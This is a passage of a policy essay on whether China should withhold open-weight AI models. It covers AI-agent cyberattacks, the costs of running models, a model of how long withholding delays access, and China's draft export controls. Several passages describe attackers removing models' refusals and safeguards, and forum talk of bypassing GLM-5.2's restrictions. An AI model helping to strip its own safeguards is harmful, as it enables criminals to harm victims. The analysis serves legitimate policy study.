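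Price may have mattered more than openness. CrowdStrike found that the planning agents in one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI used for its network tests, those tokens would cost about $17 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and about $1,200 with Opus 4.6. An intelligence service can afford either. But for a small criminal gang that wants to attack 200 organisations, the total would be about $3,400 with V4-Pro and $240,000 with Opus 4.6 if each attack used as many tokens. The gang could also get the low price from DeepSeek's own service, without needing open weights.

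Other groups already use the same tool. Microsoft found another China-linked group, Storm-0940, using ARTEX to break into ConnectWise Cloud Backup. In several attacks, the group gained privileged cloud access less than three hours after picking a target. Google's analysts have seen ARTEX in incidents since late August, some of them carried out by extortion gangs. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* describes a campaign in which attackers took data from South Korean financial organisations. iTnews reports that CrowdStrike thinks a single person in China was probably responsible. That person is closer to the kind of attacker an open model would help, but CrowdStrike's summary doesn't name the model.

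CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over. Some of the increase may come from investigators learning what to look for. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate, including a paid version.

Kaspersky, another security company, described a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers broke in by hand and then installed an AI agent, which took control of administrators' accounts within three to four days. The attackers also exported a database. They used CyberStrikeAI, a different open-source program for running hacking agents. This case shows that AI agents can seriously harm ordinary victims, but neither it nor the Korean case connects the harm to a downloaded Chinese model.

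### Misuse that nobody sees

In biology, the recorded misuse stops at an earlier stage. The clearest case, which Anthropic could detect because it hosts Claude, was at most attempted misuse. Anthropic said only that this use of Claude could support biological weapons development, a description that could fit anyone from a careless researcher to a terrorist, and CBS News doesn't report that anyone made a weapon.

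Even so, it is some evidence that p isn't zero. Some people asked a closely watched American model for dangerous help even though they risked a ban and a report to the authorities. People with the same purpose would risk neither if they used a private copy of GLM-5.2, and some of them have probably thought of this.

The argument for withholding depends most on whether attackers have used downloaded weights to cause serious harm that a hosted model would have prevented. Investigators did not show this in any of the cases from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Kaspersky and Anthropic. They could show it if they seized a server and found the model on it, along with a record of the attacker's requests and evidence that hosted models had refused the same ones. A government that waits for such proof will probably wait until after several more releases. To act sooner, it would have to rely on tests and its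 own estimate of how many attackers go undetected.

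## Who is harmed when a state releases a model

The attacks that security companies traced to AI agents in the autumn of 2026 mostly hit organisations outside China, including a Greek government body and South Korean financial firms. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and is unlikely to count that attack as a harm of releasing models openly.

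A Chinese government that considers only its own interests has a reason to withhold a model if people would use it to harm China and withholding it would stop them. Both conditions depend on whether the attacker is a foreign intelligence agency, a dissident, a criminal gang or a terrorist group.

### Rival states

The United States is the most capable government that might attack Chinese systems, and a Chinese release gives it almost nothing because, as Webster points out, it can already get Mythos's hacking ability if it wants it. He thinks China was "very vulnerable" to sabotage and espionage by such an adversary before language models existed, so a new open model changes the form of the threat more than its size. He also assumes that Chinese defenders are protecting the most critical systems with whatever tools they can get.

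Withholding could even backfire. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding the model leaves that state's ability unchanged but takes a useful tool away from defenders. Publishing it with safeguards is then better for society if

b + h − m > ρ × I

Here b is the yearly gain from ordinary uses, h is the harm that defenders prevent each year with the model, m is the yearly harm from opportunists who would otherwise have had nothing, I is the one-time loss from being unable to recall the weights, and ρ is the discount rate. The formula has no term for the hostile state. If Beijing withheld the model, it could avoid some of the loss to defenders by giving private copies to Chinese banks and power companies, but withholding it still wouldn't deprive Washington of anything.

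A country with good hackers but no frontier model of its own, such as India, would gain more from a Chinese release. Webster asks whether any attacker already has the skill, computing power and motive to attack China and lacks only a better model. His answer is "maybe and maybe not", and few people outside the intelligence agencies could give a more definite one.

### Dissidents

Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will close its models once dissidents can use them against the Communist Party, because the Party controls the channels dissidents would need to reach an audience. People in China go online through several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who tried to mobilise large numbers of people, with or without AI. If discontent were strong enough to overwhelm the police, the Party would be in danger anyway.

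His other two reasons are weaker. Other people can train out the political discipline that developers train into the weights, as they have done with refusals. The most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, but writing a leaflet doesn't require a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. So his argument depends mainly on Beijing's control of online platforms.

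That control wouldn't stop an exile from using a model to break into a police database and then publishing the contents abroad. Officials might well fear this more than AI-written leaflets, but it is a hacking risk, and criminals would pose it too.

### Criminals and terrorists

Criminals gain more from open weights than governments do, because criminals risk exposure when they use hosted models. Saxe explains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that developers log how their hosted models are used, so if hackers are discovered later, defenders can learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run unobserved. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant said that within weeks of the model's release, hackers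 on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get past its restrictions.

Some of these people would probably attack China. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor, writes that both countries face direct threats from AI-enabled hacking, biological risks and manipulated information. Kyle Chan, an American contributor, gives the example of an attack on a bank or utility that destabilises a country's financial or energy system. People who join such a dialogue are looking for common ground, and none of the contributors estimates how much of the harm would fall on China. Still, a gang that chooses victims for their money and poor security has little reason to spare Chinese companies.

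Chan also warns of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restricted AI system in either country. He wants the two governments to agree on common limits for what models will do. But an attacker who can remove an open model's refusals doesn't need a developer with lax rules, so common limits on hosted models would make open ones more attractive to criminals.

Some of the worst harm could fall on countries that Beijing is courting. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, notes that many developing countries are especially exposed to cybercrime and attacks on infrastructure, and are less able to enforce their laws. He thinks even a small group could cause serious disruption in some of them, with effects across borders. If criminals used Chinese models to shut down hospitals in a country that had joined WAICO, China's new AI organisation, Beijing would find it harder to promote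 the organisation, even if there were no victims in China.

Terrorists are far rarer, but China has more to lose from a biological attack. Hackers can choose a target in one country, but a contagious pathogen released in Europe or America would probably reach China. About a sixth of the world's people live there, so if a pandemic affected every country equally, China would suffer about a sixth of the harm, close to the 20 per cent in the earlier invented example. Beijing's interest in restraint is therefore clearest in biology, although the evidence that models help attackers is weakest there.

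### Blame

If a cyber catastrophe were traced to a Chinese model, China could face accusations, "justified and otherwise" in Webster's words, like those it faced over Covid. Covid also hurt China badly, but the cyber catastrophe might not harm China directly at all.

Covid is a useful comparison, but blame depends on what investigators can find out. The publisher of Kimi K3 is known, whereas people still argue about where Covid came from. But a victim may never learn which model an attacker used. CrowdStrike couldn't identify one of the two models in the campaign against 200 organisations, and a gang can alter and rename a model it has downloaded. After a catastrophe, investigators might therefore find a clear link to a Chinese company or no link to any developer.

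A state could also be blamed for an attack it did not carry out. Chan notes that a non-state group could disguise an attack to look as if it came from another country. If investigators found a Chinese model on the attacker's server, some people in Washington would probably suspect the Chinese government, especially since hackers linked to China already use Chinese models. Chan suggests an emergency line between the two governments to clear up such cases. Beijing could also point out that the developer had published an ordinary commercial product that a criminal then altered, though this defence would be less convincing if outsiders had warned about the model before its release.

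### Few people can run the largest models

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang in July that publishing the weights of China's most advanced models changes little. The engineer argued that most people lack the computing power to run the models at a scale that would threaten national security, and that the United States, the one actor that has it, already has stronger models. The engineer is right about the United States, but the argument about everyone else is much weaker because an attacker can rent the computing power.

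Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for Kimi K3, which would be very expensive to buy, but Dugan (2026) found in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* that the model fits on eight. DigitalOcean, the cloud company that published the article, was renting out eight suitable AMD chips for about $38 an hour. The listing *Kimi K3* on the rental marketplace Vast.ai offers the model on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, which would cost about $87 an hour at the late-November price in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

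Dugan estimates that eight AMD chips can handle at least 40 requests at once, even if each is as long as the model allows. If the B300s can do the same, a gang could run 40 agents all weekend for about $4,200.

Smaller models are cheaper still to run. Z.ai released the weights of the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The weights would take up about 160 gigabytes if compressed to four bits per parameter. A software developer who writes as jyn estimates in *a year to fix security* that the model runs on $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware.

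| What an attacker could pay for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |
| The same with GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| The same with Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 |
| Kimi K3 on eight rented AMD chips, July 2026 | $38 an hour |
| Kimi K3 on eight rented B300 chips, November 2026 | $87 an hour |
| GLM-5.3 Flash on the attacker's own machine | $5,000 to $15,000 once |

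AISI based the first three figures on advertised prices for 100 million tokens, and it ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. The figures also cover attempts rather than successful attacks, and GLM-5.2 completed only about a third of the steps on average. Commey adds that the figures leave out the attackers' labour and the cost of gaining access to a target.

Rising chip rental prices won't keep many criminals out. The cloud company Nebius raised its B300 price by about 21 per cent on 1 October, to $9.50 an hour per chip, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. If prices doubled from their November level, the gang's weekend rental would cost about $8,300, which criminals who extort money from companies could still afford.

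A company that rents out machines to run the model knows who paid, unless the customer used a false name or a stolen card, and it can switch the machines off. But it doesn't normally see what the customer asks the model, so it has much less evidence of misuse than the developer of a hosted model would. Beijing would see even less, because the machines may be in another country. DigitalOcean's AMD chips, for example, are in Atlanta and Richmond.

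An attacker with a machine at home avoids the rental company too, but has to accept a slower model. jyn cites a test in which GLM-5.3 Flash produced about 20 tokens a second, or 1.7 million a day, on a graphics card costing around $6,000. One such machine could work steadily on a few targets but couldn't run a campaign against hundreds. Vast.ai also lists versions of Kimi K3 compressed to one or two bits per parameter, which need much less memory but probably perform worse.

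What small models can do is less certain than what they cost. Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming card lag the frontier by up to a year, but cautioned that the true lag might be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle reports that he gave small open models the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos, and they recovered much of the same analysis. But the models received a lot of help, including which code to look at and a description of the flaw, according to *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated*.

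That objection matters less for attackers who work from published fixes, since a public fix already gives them much of the help that Fort gave the models. Long before small models can find new flaws by themselves, they may therefore be useful against organisations that are slow to update their computers.

The Z.ai engineer is probably right that a gang can't threaten the Chinese state by renting eight chips, since sabotage on a national scale would take many skilled people and many machines. But criminals can still do a lot of damage to Chinese companies, and the cost of computing won't prevent that.

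### Whom withholding delays

If attackers can afford to run a model, the effect of releasing it depends on how soon they would otherwise get an equally useful one. In Commey's mathematical model, this depends on λ, the yearly rate at which a group finds a substitute. An attacker might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or wait for a rival to publish something similar, and λ is the sum of the rates for these routes. With invented rates of 0.10 for theft, 0.25 for distillation and 0.60 for a rival's release, λ would be 0.95.

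Commey assumes that the waits follow an exponential distribution, so someone who hasn't found a substitute yet is always equally likely to find one in the next month. If the model is worth q units of capability to the group, release adds q times the chance that the group would still have no substitute at year t:

q × exp(−λt)

The same formula applies to defenders, such as a hospital's security team without access to Mythos. The table uses Commey's baseline rates and sets q to 1 for everyone.

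| Group | λ | Average wait | Added at 6 months | Added at 1 year | Added at 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunists with no substitute | about 0 | indefinite | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

After a year, release has expanded access more for ordinary defenders than for sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. Commey proves that withholding gives the adversaries an advantage in access whenever their λ, the rate at which they find substitutes, is higher than the defenders'. He measures the advantage by comparing how long each group can expect to have a substitute, with later years discounted at a rate ρ. This discounted time is λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)). At his baseline ρ of 0.35, it is 2.09 years for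 adversaries and 1.90 for defenders.

This is a reason not to assume that restriction always favours defenders, but it doesn't justify release. Opportunists gain more than either of the other groups. After a year, release has added 0.50 units of capability for defenders and about 1.39 for the two kinds of attacker together. If a unit lets either kind of attacker do as much harm as it lets defenders prevent, release enables more harm than it prevents. To offset the attackers' gain, a unit would have to let defenders prevent about 2.8 times as much harm as it lets attackers do, even before Commey's penalty for irreversibility.

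Adversaries may also get more out of the same model than defenders do. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to them. After a year, release has added more for the adversaries (0.68) than for the defenders (0.61).

Beijing could also raise the defenders' rate by giving Chinese banks and hospitals private copies, so that they would hardly have to wait. Commey gives a case in which defenders have a rate (λ) of 1.5 and adversaries only 0.2. After a year, release then adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders. A hospital in Kenya would probably not get a private copy, so withholding could protect Chinese defenders while leaving foreign ones worse off.

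A delay helps only if defenders use it in time. Commey calculates the chance that a selected defender puts its protection in place before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. In his baseline case, where defenders need about five months on average, a two-week delay like Z.ai's succeeds about 9 per cent of the time and a six-month delay about 60 per cent. Even an unlimited delay succeeds only about 72 per cent of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first.

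### How much the assumptions matter

Commey's rates are illustrative, and he says nobody has measured the real ones. To see how much they matter, he compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. The developer could offer only controlled access, give selected defenders an early copy and publish later, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish with minimal restrictions. Controlled access was best in 18.3 per cent of the combinations. The figure fell to 7.7 per cent when he narrowed the ranges of the inputs and rose to 32.3 per cent when he widened them. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't the probability that withholding is right.

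Controlled access was best more often when there was more opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5 per cent of cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2 per cent in the highest. A Chinese official who wanted to apply the model would therefore need to know how many people would misuse an open release and could not get the ability another way. The forum posts about GLM-5.2 show that such people may exist, but not how many there are or how much damage they could do.

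The assumption that opportunists have no substitute is also doubtful for Chinese models. Opportunists won't steal weights or distil a hosted model, but they can download a rival's release as easily as anyone else. If a comparable open model came out every six months on average, everyone's λ would be at least 2, and after a year a release would have added only about 0.14 even for opportunists. Commey also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently, but a public release gives one to every group on the same day, so withholding a model protects people only until someone else releases a comparable one.

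### The company, the state and the world

A developer has less reason than its government to worry about any of these attackers, because it bears a smaller share of the harm. In Commey's model, this can lead a developer to publish too much, but a company that earns its money from hosted access may withhold too much. Anthropic, for example, keeps its subscription revenue when it withholds a model, but doesn't bear all of the harm to defenders who can't use it.

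A state bears more of the harm than the developer does, but less than the whole world does. Beijing bears the harm to all Chinese victims, and the blame, but not the losses of a bank in Brazil. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which releasing a model adds $15 billion of expected harm worldwide. The figures for the developer and the world are also invented.

| Who decides | Gain from publishing | Share of the harm | Cost of the harm | Better choice |
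|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $0.5bn | 1% | $0.15bn | Publish |
| The Chinese state | $2bn | 20% | $3bn | Withhold |
| The whole world | $20bn | 100% | $15bn | Publish |

Here the state is more cautious than its own company, and more cautious than the world should want, because most of the benefits go to foreigners. If the worldwide gain were only $10 billion, the state's selfish choice would also be the best one for the world. If nearly all the victims were abroad and China bore only 5 per cent of the harm, its cost would fall to $0.75 billion and China would release the model, regardless of the effect on other countries.

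The government can also change the developer's choice without banning the release. In the example, the developer would withhold the model if it expected to bear more than about 3.3 per cent of the harm, through fines, lawsuits or the loss of official favour. A company that has to stay on good terms with Beijing might withhold the model well before any law required it to.

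## What the Chinese government has done, and why

Official Chinese guidance has warned about AI misuse since at least September 2025. But the government's most direct step towards controlling exports of model weights came from the Commerce Ministry, which handles trade. China's draft rules for the strongest models are based on the models' size and rank rather than on what a criminal could do with them.

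### Warnings without force

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a set of guidelines for developers and regulators, which expert bodies drew up under the direction of China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, warned that extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also treated open models as a separate risk, partly because faults in a published model spread to whatever people build on it. Beijing was therefore already aware of the risk of misuse almost seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

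The framework is guidance, however, and it doesn't require developers to get permission before publishing weights. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026. Between the two versions, Chinese companies published DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

### The July meetings

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department claimed the power to control AI models as exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had not previously treated a model itself as a controlled item or counted giving someone access to a model as exporting it.

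Chinese officials began private talks about similar limits the same month. Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, also took part. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper that relayed the report, said the talks covered limiting foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. The limits could cover closed models and some open-weight ones, and might apply only to unreleased models.

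Misuse by criminals hardly features in this account. The officials also discussed making it an offence under national security law to leak or steal core AI technology, and restricting who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups. These measures would help keep technology in Chinese hands but would not stop criminals from downloading a model. Officials did fear that the United States would use Mythos to find flaws in Chinese software, but withholding Chinese models would do little to protect China from that. Officials and Chinese security companies agreed that China should build its own equivalent of Mythos.

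The meetings produced no decision. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) described options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The newsletter advised businesses relying on Chinese open models to have a backup supplier.

### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or need a licence to export. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, five in biomedicine and 12 in solar power.

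The catalogue's history has little to do with misuse. ChinaTalk (2026) describes recent editions as a list of technologies in which China's dominance gives it leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing and the manufacture of magnets and batteries. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

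The law firm Akin's guide to the draft, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), lists the AI entries. The table shows the main ones and the most likely purpose of each.

| Draft entry | Treatment | Likeliest purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools that write malicious code and change it to avoid detection | Prohibited | Preventing misuse |
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited | Protecting state data |
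| Powerful agents used in defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems | Prohibited | Protecting state systems |
| AI tools that help find software flaws | Licence | Preventing misuse or keeping an advantage |
| Weights and other core technology of the strongest models | Licence | Protecting intellectual property |
| Models trained on China's "important data" | Licence | Protecting state data |
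| Some designs for AI chips and memory chips | Licence | Protecting intellectual property |
| Translation of Chinese and ethnic minority languages | Licence | State security |

Most entries apply only above a stated level of performance. The ban on malicious-code tools, for example, covers tools that meet specified thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

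For the strongest models, the licence requirement covers not just weights but also source code, architecture, important checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and techniques for training a model or running it faster. A foreign competitor would want all of these, while a hacker who wants to break into a bank needs the weights but has no use for a faster way to train the next model.

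### How the three tests combine

A model falls under the licence requirement if it meets any one of three tests:

- training it took at least 10^26 operations (individual calculations);
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten.

Press summaries differ on which models the proposal would cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says it would restrict models that were trained on "important data" and also have 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. On that reading, a developer could avoid the restriction by keeping important data out of its training set. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats the data and the thresholds as separate grounds for control.

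The lawyers support Shivam's reading. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, describes the three tests as alternatives, as do Akin and ChinaTalk. It says that important data fall under a separate entry. A model is exempt from that entry if the important data were lawfully available to the public, or if they made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer met further conditions, such as making sure that the model didn't reproduce them. The firm warns that a model exempt from the data entry may still need a licence because of its size, training or rank.

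### Two models put to the tests

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the size threshold, but it doesn't reach the training compute threshold. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached that threshold, and that the largest training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the amount required.

Moonshot's mixture-of-experts design keeps the amount of computation down. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Moonshot's design activates about 104 billion parameters, so the number of tokens needed to reach the threshold is

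10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14

or about 160 trillion. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the same design could train on only about 32 trillion. This is probably why the draft has a size test at all, since a test of computation alone would currently miss every Chinese model.

A model with 1 trillion parameters is below the size threshold and, if it is Chinese, almost certainly below the training threshold too. Whether it needs a licence then depends on its rank in evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms. According to ChinaTalk, a model qualifies if it places in the top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or "others". The draft doesn't specify which evaluations count.

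| Model, before publication | 10^26 operations | 2 trillion parameters | World top ten | Licence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of Kimi K3 | No | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, ninth on one ranking | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, eleventh at best | No | No | No | Only if another entry applies |

Kimi K3 would not need a licence because the draft excludes technology that is already public, but a future model of the same size would. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

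### Why size and rank are poor measures of danger

A size test can miss improvements in hacking ability. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at developing cyberattacks, although it is no larger. According to ChinaTalk, none of Z.ai's models exceeds 2 trillion parameters, so the size test would have let through the model that the American testing centre CAISI rated the best open-weight model at hacking.

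The size test also doesn't account for safety work. Moonshot deliberately made the filtered version of Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking, but it is the same size as the unfiltered version, so the same requirement would apply to both. A developer could avoid the requirement by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, which would be about as dangerous as one with 2 trillion.

Size is somewhat relevant because larger models tend to be more capable, but they are also harder to run. The test covers models that need at least eight expensive chips, but not GLM-5.3 Flash, which a criminal can run at home.

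A licensing rule based on rank has different faults. Akin notes that the draft uses a model's rank at the time of export. A model ranked ninth in March would need a licence then, but not in June if two better models had come out, even though it could do just as much damage. Dropping the requirement would make sense only if attackers could use the two better models instead, and closed models with good controls would be little use to them. Safety is also one of the rankings, so a model could need a licence because it was one of the safest in the world.

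Officials could use the ranking test to withhold dangerous models by choosing a ranking of hacking ability, since "specialised abilities" is vague enough to include hacking. They could just as easily use the test to withhold a model that was merely popular abroad.

A test aimed at misuse would check, for example, whether a model can complete a network attack without expert help, and whether it still can after someone removes its safeguards. The UK and American institutes already run such tests. These tests are slower and harder to interpret than counting parameters, which may be why the ministry preferred a number that every developer knows. The figure of 10^26 operations also appeared in a 2023 American executive order and in California's law on frontier AI, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice.

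### Malicious code and pathogens

The entries that best fit a concern about misuse are narrower. In a statement reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the ministry says that tools for generating malicious code could threaten national security and "the common security of humanity" if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. It proposes to ban their export, with no licence available.

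The ban's effect on open-weight models depends on whether it covers general models that can write malicious code or only tools built for that purpose. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that officials may consider whether a system is specifically or mainly meant for a sensitive use. If so, GLM-5.3 would probably fall outside the ban because, although it can build attacks, it is mainly a programming assistant. If the ban also covers such general models, Z.ai could not legally publish a successor to GLM-5.3, and the ban would restrict open release far more than the three tests do.

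The entry for tools that find software flaws has the same ambiguity. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, so a successor might need a licence even if it were small and low-ranked. Defenders need such tools too, which may explain why the draft proposes a licence rather than a ban. But a government that wants to know about flaws before its rivals do would also want to keep these tools within the country.

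In biology, the draft would prohibit the export of techniques for giving pathogens new functions, including by repeatedly growing them in new hosts or cells. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exemptions for drug companies don't apply to these techniques. The ministry gives national biosecurity and the protection of human health as reasons. But Akin's list has no AI entry that depends on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A language model that explained the prohibited techniques would need a licence only if it were large enough or ranked highly enough, or if it fell under some other entry.

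### What the draft leaves open

The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API, website, app or online software service, and could use lightweight versions on their own devices. Installing the full model on machines abroad would count as an export, but a Chinese company that installed it in its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

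The Americans had claimed in June that access was an export. Beijing's draft doesn't treat access as an export and controls the transfer of the technology instead. This suits a government that wants to stop competitors from copying models while Chinese companies sell them services. It would also suit a government worried about misuse, because hosted models are easier to police. So excluding access from the controls doesn't show which motive matters more.

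The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, and says companies will basically be able to export as soon as they file. This is backwards for anyone worried about criminals. Moonshot might have to wait for an official to approve a sale of its weights to one Japanese bank, but it would get automatic approval to offer the same weights to the whole world, which is a much bigger risk.

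An automatic licence makes more sense as a way to protect intellectual property, since open-weight releases usually leave out the training data and code. The draft would let a company release the finished model but require a proper licence before it sold them.

Akin says that automatic licensing is available for restricted technologies, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model fell under the ban on malicious-code tools. Technology that is already public is outside the controls even if it belongs to a prohibited category, so the catalogue wouldn't cover copies of a hacking tool that people have already published. Developers eligible for automatic licensing would still need a licence, just as National Law Review says drug companies would still need approval under the same kind of procedure. Having to file before publishing would give officials notice of the release and a chance to object.

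In August, Cheung and Wang expected Beijing to require a security review before frontier models were openly released, and to keep the most sensitive ones in China. The October draft sorts technology into tiers, as Chinese scholars had proposed, but it is more lenient towards open models than Cheung and Wang expected, because the developer of a restricted open model would automatically get a licence instead of facing a review.

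The ministry also promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports that WAICO members need for joint work. This promise fits the diplomatic case for openness better than the case for restraint.

### What is in force

Only the registration requirement is in force. Since 16 October 2026, a company has had to register with MOFCOM before it exports any of the 40 listed technologies. This also applies to exports that were already under way. The company must state the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

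Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets a foreigner take control of the company that owns it. MOFCOM can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example, but the announcement isn't explicit about whether a public download counts. The form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

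Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with well over 2 trillion parameters, on 4 November, less than three weeks after registration began. If publishing it required registration, officials had a chance to object and let it go ahead. Otherwise, the only rule in force doesn't cover the kind of release that people worried about misuse want to control.

The bans, licences, exemptions and promise of automatic approval are all still proposals. Comments closed on 15 November, and no final rules seem to have appeared by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) said the final scope was undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated the changes as a proposal. These notes were posted on 1 and 3 December, but law firms sometimes post notes weeks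 after writing them, so they are only modest evidence that the rules were not yet final.

It would be normal for the AI rules to take some months to come into effect. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes changes to export controls that the ministry proposed on 2 January 2025. Those changes took effect that July, while an earlier draft took about a year. At those speeds, the AI rules would take effect between about May and October 2027. Chinese developers will probably have published several more models by then.

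The text may also become milder. *因时而变* (段, 鲁 et al., 2024) describes how the ministry cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 in December 2023 and narrowed some new entries on advanced technology after companies commented on the draft. AI companies have an interest in asking for similar changes, especially to the size test. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

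In an emergency, Beijing could act without waiting for the catalogue. According to Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a guide to exporting AI products, the Foreign Trade Law lets MOFCOM temporarily prohibit or restrict exports of an unlisted technology if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. So officials who thought a particular model was too dangerous to publish could try to block it, whatever the final rules on parameters are.

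### Misuse, property or bargaining

In its statement, the ministry gives misuse as a reason for the AI controls, but its example is malicious-code tools. It does not explain how limiting the export of a 2-trillion-parameter model would keep weapons from criminals. It also says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

ChinaTalk interprets the entries on frontier models, chips and computing clusters as mainly protecting intellectual property, and those on training data, hacking and minority languages as mainly protecting the state. It places the entries on agents and detectors of AI-generated content in between. This interpretation fits the details of the draft better than the ministry's general statement does. The frontier-model entry covers methods that are useful to competitors but not to hackers, and its ranking test singles out models that lead the world.

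The ministry's plan for updating the catalogue also suggests that the controls are meant to protect a lead rather than prevent misuse. The ministry has promised to remove technologies once they are no longer advanced, and there is no point in protecting a lead in a method that everyone has overtaken. If the aim were to prevent misuse, it would make sense to keep a control until defenders had fixed the flaws that a model could exploit, or until attackers could get the same ability elsewhere.

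*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who said the update was necessary both for national security and to prevent the outflow of core technologies. Xi Jinping does not really separate these aims. In a 2020 speech quoted by ChinaTalk, he said that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. An official who calls the licence requirement a security measure may therefore sincerely mean that it protects Chinese technology, without having hackers in mind.

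The registration rules fit this view too. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. A Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal, though no one claimed that Meta's ownership would lead criminals to misuse Manus. ChinaTalk says the new rule on foreign takeovers in effect writes the Manus case into export law.

Some commentators see the list as a bargaining tool. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), from a Hong Kong news site, argues that Washington restricts chips and chipmaking tools, and that China is now building matching leverage in fields where it leads. Beijing adjusts export controls to suit its relations with Washington. On 24 November it extended a suspension of some controls on exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China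 to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). A draft list that Beijing can tighten, soften or delay would be useful in talks with Washington.

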